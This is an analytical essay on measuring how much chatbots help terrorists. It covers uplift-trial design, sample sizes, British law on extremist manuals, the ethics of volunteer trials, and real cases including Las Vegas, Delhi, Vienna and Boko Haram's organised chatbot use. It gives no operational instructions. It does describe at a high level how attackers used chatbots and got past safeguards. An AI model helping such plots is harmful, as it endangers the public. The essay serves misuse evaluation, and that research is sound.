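Volunteers need not match terrorists in skill if researchers record each person's education, practical experience and familiarity with AI. Suppose the uplift is 2 points for people with a science degree and 10 for people without one. If records of past offenders suggest that 80% of attackers have no such degree, the estimate for attackers is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points, whatever the mix of volunteers. Each group of volunteers must still be large enough to give a reliable figure.

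Differences in motive and patience are harder to correct. Amazon gave each participant a page about an invented attacker's life and path to extremism, which may help them imagine the role but does not make them work at it for months. Paying a bonus for success might bring their motivation closer to a real attacker's. Researchers could randomly offer some participants a much larger bonus and see whether the uplift changes when people try harder. Former militants would be more realistic participants. Researchers can interview them, as Kenney did, but should not ask them to practise.

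### Reading the manuals can be a crime

A realistic control arm would include extremist manuals, and in Britain reading one can be a crime. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A 2019 amendment (text published by Better Regulation) extended this to viewing such information online.

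Anyone with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the same amendment lists academic research and journalism as examples. This should protect a university team, and probably its volunteers if they read the material only for the trial. It is less clear whether the defence covers an AI company testing its own product, although the Act allows for other reasonable excuses.

The police can still arrest someone who has a defence. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that a judge must let the jury decide whether an excuse is reasonable unless no jury could possibly accept that excuse, according to *R v AY (2010)*, a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. The Act did not yet mention research at the time of the ruling, but a jury might still have to decide whether a particular study really was academic research. A careful team would get legal advice and contact the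 police before starting.

The same law can apply to the treatment arm. If a chatbot's answer would be useful to a bomber, a volunteer who reads it online may be viewing the kind of information the Act covers. A harmless proxy task avoids this problem in both arms, because the researchers can replace the manuals with a file on an innocent subject.

### Consent, exposure and secrecy

Ethics committees sometimes let volunteers play terrorists. For *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, researchers asked 105 students in Cologne to imagine belonging to a terrorist network and choose a place to attack, then gave them a lie-detection test. The students had read about the procedure and signed a consent form beforehand, and a committee at Maastricht University had approved the experiment. However, they spent at most 15 minutes on their choice, and nobody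 specified the kind of attack. An uplift trial takes days or weeks, and its participants may gain new skills.

Consent is difficult to get when the task is a proxy. Volunteers who know that their project stands in for a bomb may behave differently or refuse to take part, but if they are not told, they have not really agreed to the research. A reasonable compromise is to tell volunteers at the start that the study is about the misuse of AI, explain at the end what each task stood for, and let them withdraw their data.

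If a trial uses extremist material or attack plans, participants may find it distressing, and a few might find it attractive. Screening and a follow-up conversation would reduce both risks. Participants should also work on the researchers' accounts and computers, so that a chatbot company does not report them to the police for doing what the trial asked.

Researchers may also have to keep some results secret, because attackers could learn which tool to use from a trial that finds large uplift. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. If researchers publish reassuring results and hold back alarming ones, the public evidence will make chatbots look safer than they are.

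Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register, where independent reviewers would examine each design before the trial starts. An institute could then at least publish how many trials it had registered. Published descriptions could also be more detailed. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that readers often can't tell from AI companies' reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving as much detail about the task as is safe. Researchers who use harmless proxies could publish nearly every detail.

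### How many people?

Researchers usually accept a false alarm one time in 20 (the 5% level) and aim for 80% power, which means that the trial would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. If p₁ is the success rate without the chatbot and p₂ is the rate with it, the number of people in each arm is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per arm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, which means replacing 7.85 with 13.

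| Success rate without and with the chatbot | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 715 |
| 5% and 15% | 140 | 230 |
| 5% and 25% | 50 | 80 |

Vaccaro and colleagues want high statistical power because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms and sets a significance level of 0.5% for new claims. A trial following both recommendations would need about 1,090 people in each arm to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 people in total.

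Suppose a trial has 50 people in each arm, and the chatbot doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. An ordinary statistical test would detect this less than one time in five. About 22% of the time, the chatbot arm would do no better than the control arm. If three people succeeded in each arm, the measured uplift would be zero, but the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so the chatbot might still have more than doubled the success rate.

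To show that a chatbot gives little uplift, researchers have to decide in advance how much uplift would be too much. They then run an equivalence test, which checks whether the true uplift is below that limit. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend this test whenever a result is not significant. Suppose the baseline is 5%, the limit is five percentage points either way and the chatbot makes no difference. The trial then needs about 325 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the limit.

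Researchers can run smaller trials by scoring the quality of the work or setting an easier task. If they score the work out of 100 and scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, about 63 people per arm are enough to detect a ten-point gain. With an easier task, detecting a doubling in the success rate from 30% to 60% takes only about 40 people per arm. However, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean success, and an easy task may not resemble a hard attack.

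### An illustration with four arms

The following design is an illustration that nobody has run. Adults from many backgrounds get four weeks and a small budget for two harmless projects. In the first, they build a camera out of cardboard and shop-bought parts and photograph a bowl of fruit. They have to find a method, choose materials and work carefully, and they learn whether they succeeded only when staff develop the film. In the second, they write a plan for a surprise party for 60 guests.

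Researchers randomly assign people to four arms:

1. web search only
2. web search and a prepared file
3. web search and a chatbot
4. web search, the file and the chatbot

The file stands in for extremist manuals and forum advice, so its quality should vary as much as theirs. It contains pages from good handbooks, amateur instructions and forum answers, some of them wrong. Nobody has measured how many mistakes real manuals contain, so the researchers have to choose an error rate and publish it.

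Everyone gets the same training in using chatbots before the assignment, as in Hong and colleagues' trial. People work at a study centre, on laptops that block AI summaries in all four arms and chatbots in the two arms that should not have them. Some will still cheat at home. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that an amnesty at the end, when people can admit this without penalty, lets researchers measure the cheating. The team has to keep the same version of the chatbot throughout.

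Suppose the share of people who produce a recognisable photograph is 20% with search only, 30% with the file, 35% with the chatbot and 38% with everything. Each pair of arms answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it shows | Invented difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and search, minus search only | Uplift for someone who would otherwise just search | 15 |
| Everything, minus file and search | Uplift for someone who already has manuals and forum advice | 8 |
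| File and search, minus search only | What manuals and forums add to search | 10 |
| Everything, minus chatbot and search | What manuals and forums still add for a chatbot user | 3 |
| Chatbot and search, minus file and search | Whether the chatbot can replace manuals and forums | 5 |
| Everything, minus search only | What the chatbot and the file add together | 18 |

The chatbot adds 15 points for people without the file and 8 for people with it, so nearly half of its benefit duplicates what is in the file.

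Smaller differences take more participants to detect. With about 135 people per arm, or 540 in all, the trial has 80% power to detect the 15-point uplift over search. Detecting the 8-point uplift for people with the file takes about 550 per arm. Even if the researchers split all 540 people between the two arms being compared and dropped the others, they would have only about an even chance of detecting it. Confirming that the two uplifts differ would take more than 1,300 people per arm. The team therefore has to decide beforehand which comparison matters most and register it as the main one.

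The main outcome is whether the participant produces a recognisable photograph. Researchers also record how long each person took, how many attempts they made, what they spent, which stages they completed and when they gave up. Before staff develop the film, participants estimate their chance of success, which shows whether the chatbot makes people overconfident. For the party, professional organisers judge whether the plan would work. As a mild test of secrecy, a staff member plays the guest of honour, sees everything the participant has posted publicly, and tries to guess what is going on.

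A chatbot would not refuse any of these tasks, so the trial measures the uplift for someone who has already got past the safeguards. A separate willingness test can show how hard it is to get past them.

The photographs are easy to grade blind. One person replaces the names with random numbers, and two others who have never met the participants describe each picture. For the party plans, participants should fill in a fixed form with a word limit, which makes a chatbot's style harder to recognise, and staff should delete remarks such as "the chatbot suggested", as Amazon's staff did. Two organisers score each plan, and a third steps in when they disagree widely. Afterwards, the graders guess which arm each plan came from. With four equal arms, they should be right about 25% of the time by chance. If they are right much more often, their opinion of chatbots may have affected the scores, and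 the photographs are the safer evidence.

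## What do real plots show about what chatbots added?

Nobody has run a trial like the four-arm design, so the best available evidence about terrorists themselves comes from real plots. Police who seize a suspect's phone may learn what the suspect asked a chatbot and what it answered, but not what the suspect would have done without it. For example, a plotter who asked ChatGPT for a shop's opening hours used AI to prepare an attack, but would otherwise have phoned the shop.

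### Four questions about a chat log

A single case has no control arm, but investigators can still narrow down what the chatbot added by asking four questions:

1. Did the person already have the information? Training records, books and browser history help to answer this.
2. Did the answer change the plan? Notes, messages and purchases from before the conversation may differ from later ones.
3. Was the answer correct? An expert can check.
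4. Did the attack depend on it? Investigators can compare the answer with what the attacker did.

A chatbot's answer gave an attack little or no uplift if the attacker already knew the information, ignored it or could have managed without it. If the attacker lacked the information and relied on a correct answer, investigators still have to estimate how easily the attacker would have found it elsewhere. A police force could test this by giving the same question and a web browser to an officer with a similar education to the attacker's, and timing the search. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a real case.

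Trials could also help investigators judge single cases. Suppose 2% of people in a trial succeed at a task without a chatbot and 4% succeed with one. At least half of the successful chatbot users would then have failed without it. If an attacker who succeeded with a chatbot resembles the participants and nothing else is known about the case, there is at least a 50% chance that the success depended on the chatbot. In general, the chance is at least (R − 1) / R, where R is the success rate with the chatbot divided by the rate without it. If R is 1.05, the minimum is about 5%. No published trial gives a value of R for bombings or shootings, so investigators have only the details of each case.

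### Las Vegas, Pirkkala, Delhi and Vienna

On 1 January 2025 a rented Tesla Cybertruck full of fireworks and fuel exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, an American special forces soldier, had shot himself just before. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, fireworks and buying a phone anonymously. The local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called the use of AI a "game changer".

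Livelsberger probably needed a chatbot less than most attackers would, because he had served in the army since 2006. His attack was also less effective than his training would suggest. *Army Green Beret Matthew Livelsberger died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound* (Copp, Durkin Richer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the explosion caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel. A federal explosives official said he would have expected a more sophisticated attack from someone with that experience. The sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned to do more damage, and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force.

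None of this proves that ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Livelsberger may have been careless or mainly intent on killing himself, and the FBI considered the bombing a likely suicide. He may also have been in a hurry. He rented the truck on a Saturday and died the following Wednesday, so a tool that saved him an afternoon might have mattered.

OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT had given him information that was already public, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. Finding it without ChatGPT might still have taken him much longer. At the time of the press conference, investigators did not know what had set off the explosion, so they could not say whether it depended on anything ChatGPT told him. They also didn't know why he had given up an earlier idea of attacking a site at the Grand Canyon. A dated chat log might show whether a chatbot influenced a change like that.

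In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. According to DW, the attacker had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A stabbing does not require a manifesto, so this help probably did not make the attack more effective. It may still have given the attacker uplift in writing the manifesto, by making it better or quicker to write.

Writing the manifesto could also have strengthened the teenage attacker's resolve. To judge whether the chatbot contributed, investigators would have to check whether the drafts became more violent over time, and whether the more violent ideas came from the chatbot or the attacker. Even then, the attacker might have reached the same resolve without a chatbot, since other people have talked themselves into violence by writing alone in a notebook.

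Information could have mattered more in the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025, because making a bomb takes more knowledge than using a knife. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This finding doesn't establish the claim in the article's title, because the group might have received refusals, mistakes or material it already had. To show that ChatGPT assisted the attack, investigators would need to know which answers the group received and whether it used them. They would also need to consider what its members could have taught each other, since a group usually has a higher baseline than a person working alone.

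In the Vienna case, Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser in April 2025 on suspicion of planning to target the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. If he had done nothing else, the main effect of his using ChatGPT was to give prosecutors evidence, which a search history might also have given them.

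### How the collections choose their cases

Several organisations have collected such cases, each with its own inclusion rule. ICCT analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots supported the plotters, looking only at preparations for violence, not propaganda. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker is broader. According to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, it contains more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". These cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

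Broekaert and Webber (2025) draw the cases in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* from their own database of plots and attacks. They found people using AI to learn about subjects ranging from explosives to avoiding detection, to create images of a planned attack, and to get personal advice on tactics. For a fourth collection, Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram and its offshoots.

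| Collection | Size | Condition for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ICCT | 12 plots | Chatbot support for a violent plot, mainly in Europe and North America |
| Tech Against Terrorism | More than 30 cases | Public case of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence with AI as an assistant |
| Broekaert and Webber | Plots and attacks in 2025 | AI used in operational planning |
| Juelich | 27 people | Former member of a Boko Haram faction who agreed to talk |

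The first three collections include only cases in which somebody used AI, so they can't measure uplift on their own. Researchers would also need to look at plots from the same years by people who didn't use a chatbot. The figure of 70 deaths has the same problem, because it counts deaths in attacks whose perpetrators used AI, whether or not the AI contributed anything.

The number of AI-assisted plots can also grow without any uplift. If there are 50 plots a year and plotters use chatbots as often as everyone else, a rise in general use from 10% to 50% will increase the number from 5 to 25. Some of the surge that Broekaert and Webber found in 2025 may therefore reflect the general spread of chatbots.

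Like the older records of convicted terrorists, the collections mostly miss people who were never caught or who gave up. Including skilled plotters who escaped notice would make chatbots look more useful, while including people who quit after a chatbot's advice failed would make chatbots look less useful, and nobody knows which group is larger.

### What former Boko Haram members say

The strongest testimony that AI has improved terrorists' operations comes from north-eastern Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from the two main factions, one of which is the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). According to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command, they were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. One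 said, "We used it a lot."

*Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes how organised this use was. From around 2023, Islamic State operatives trained ISWAP members to use AI and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. The factions set up teams of five to 20 people to question chatbots and pass on the answers. Former members said AI had helped them maintain stolen firearms, improve their drones, attack in smaller units and lose fewer men to their own bombs. They said they had also used it to work out how to get motorcycles across the trenches around fortified bases.

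ASIS concludes that all this indicates uplift, which it defines as an improvement that does not require significantly more resources. That definition leaves out what the group would have achieved without AI. A permanent team of up to 20 people is also a considerable resource, and it might have solved many of the same problems with only a good internet connection.

One former fighter compared AI with experimenting. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," he told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). That baseline is plausible for a group repairing stolen weapons, but the group had other ways to learn. *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, from the South African broadcaster eNCA, mentions the internet and both foreign and homegrown expertise. Foreign trainers also introduced some of the fighters to chatbots,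 using a projector in a room full of senior members. If the trainers taught other skills during the same years, some of the improvement may be due to that teaching.

The former members are worth taking seriously because commanders see whether an attack works, and the factions kept assigning people to this job, which they would be less likely to do if the answers were useless. The stories are also specific, and some describe problems for which there may be no manual.

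There are also reasons to be cautious about Juelich's interviews. In *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), published by MCAC, a Maryland security centre, she says it is generally hard to get people to talk about the subject, and that she needed to build a lot of trust despite having worked on it for almost a decade. Those who agreed may have been unusually interested in AI. They were also recalling events from a year or more earlier, and may have exaggerated AI's part, either to make their work sound advanced or to play down their own role.

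An honest user can still misjudge how much a tool helps, just as novices in the Scale AI study were often wrong when they felt certain. A fighter who repairs a gun with a chatbot's help can see that the gun works, but can't see whether an experienced colleague could have repaired it just as quickly.

Researchers could check some of these claims. They could compare the date of the first motorcycle attack across a trench with the date of the AI training. If some units got an AI team later than others, the late units could serve as a rough control group. Interviewers could also ask every former member for examples of advice that failed.

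If the uplift is real, it may not apply to a lone attacker in Europe. Boko Haram has weapons, explosives, experienced fighters and places to practise, so missing information may be all that holds up a project. That is rarely true of a lone attacker. The uplift also concerns ordinary weapons. Some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, but The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich's conclusion that the group's use of AI "remains conventional".

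### Efficiency or new capability?

Two months before Juelich's study came out, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued that people often overstate the danger of terrorists using generative AI. They consider what the technology can do, how easily terrorists can get it and what effect it has. They accept that chatbots are easy to get in most places and can speed up propaganda and research on targets. But terrorists could already research targets from a laptop, and in the cases the three reviewed, AI made existing work more efficient without giving anyone a new capability.

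Their argument is partly historical. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but have mostly kept to simple tools for attacks. President Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists might launch devastating cyberattacks. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and terrorists have since killed many people with knives and vehicles. Glazzard and his co-authors also warn that time and money spent on imagined AI attacks can't go to other counter-terrorism work.

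The cases from Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Vienna fit this view fairly well. None shows an attacker doing something that would have been impossible without AI, though greater efficiency is still uplift.

By saving time, a chatbot can also let someone with little patience finish a task they would otherwise have abandoned. If a chatbot cut Breivik's 200 hours of searching to 40, someone who would have given up after 50 hours could now finish. Case studies will tend to miss this effect, because detecting it requires knowing when a person would have given up.

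Glazzard and his co-authors also rely on the lack of evidence for anything more dramatic. Hadley replies that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. Broekaert and Clarke likewise think the small number of known plots reflects how little outsiders can see. If terrorists' use of chatbots doubled every year and cases took 18 months to become public, current use would be about 2.8 times what the public record showed.

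Boko Haram illustrates the lag. Glazzard and his co-authors cite the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. Juelich then learned from interviews that ISWAP had been training people to use it since around 2023. The list of known cases has also grown since Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, wrote of only one. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has listed others from Singapore, Israel, Finland and the United States.

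The lag is a good reason to expect more use than the public record shows. It is much weaker evidence about uplift, because the missing cases could resemble Vienna as easily as Boko Haram. The lag also means the known cases mostly involve older models. The use Juelich describes dates mainly from 2024, and models have become much more capable since. AI companies say their safeguards have improved too, so nobody can tell from the old cases whether a plotter would get more or less help today.

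### Attacks before and after chatbots

If chatbots gave terrorists substantial uplift, attacks might become more sophisticated or fail less often. Researchers could look for such a change in records of all known attacks, which would avoid studying only chatbot users. But this is difficult because terrorist attacks are rare.

ASIS reports that European Union countries recorded 58 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2024 and 45 in 2025. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large between two such years about one time in five, so the fall does not show that chatbots are harmless.

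Success rates are no easier to use. In 2024 the attackers completed 34 of the 58 attacks, or 59%. If chatbots raised that share to 69%, the sample-size formula for trials shows that researchers would need about 360 attacks from before the change and 360 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At about 50 attacks a year, they would need seven years of records for each period. If a fifth of attackers used chatbots and only they improved by ten points, the overall rate would rise by two points. Researchers would then need about 9,400 attacks, or nearly two centuries of records, for each period.

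Experts could instead rate how sophisticated each plot was. This would require data on fewer attacks, just as a trial can be smaller if it scores the quality of work. But the experts would need detailed records, and a large rise in sophistication across all plots is unlikely if most plotters don't use chatbots or don't need them. ASIS notes that most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods.

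Sophistication also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Broekaert and Clarke write that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A researcher who saw only this decline might have blamed whatever new technology the group had adopted that year. Completion rates depend on the police as well as the attackers. If chat logs helped the police stop more plots, attacks could fail more often even as plotters became more competent.

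Comparing plotters from the same years who did and did not use chatbots would avoid some of these problems. But people may turn to chatbots because they have chosen a difficult attack. In the invented figures below, chatbots help bombers a little and make no difference to knife attackers.

| Type of attack | Succeeded with a chatbot | Succeeded without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 20 of 80 (25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
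| Knife attack | 12 of 20 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All attacks | 32 of 100 (32%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

Chatbot users succeed much less often overall, but only because most of them attempted bombings. Researchers would have to compare bombers with bombers, which leaves even fewer cases in each group. They would also have to account for skill, since a trained bomb-maker may not bother to ask a chatbot.

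Police forces could make such comparisons more useful by recording the same facts about every plot, whether or not it involved a chatbot: the method, the suspect's training, the sources the suspect consulted and how far the plot got. If there is a chat log, investigators could also record their answers to the four questions. Several countries would have to pool their records for years to get enough cases, and count plots that failed for lack of skill as carefully as those that killed people.
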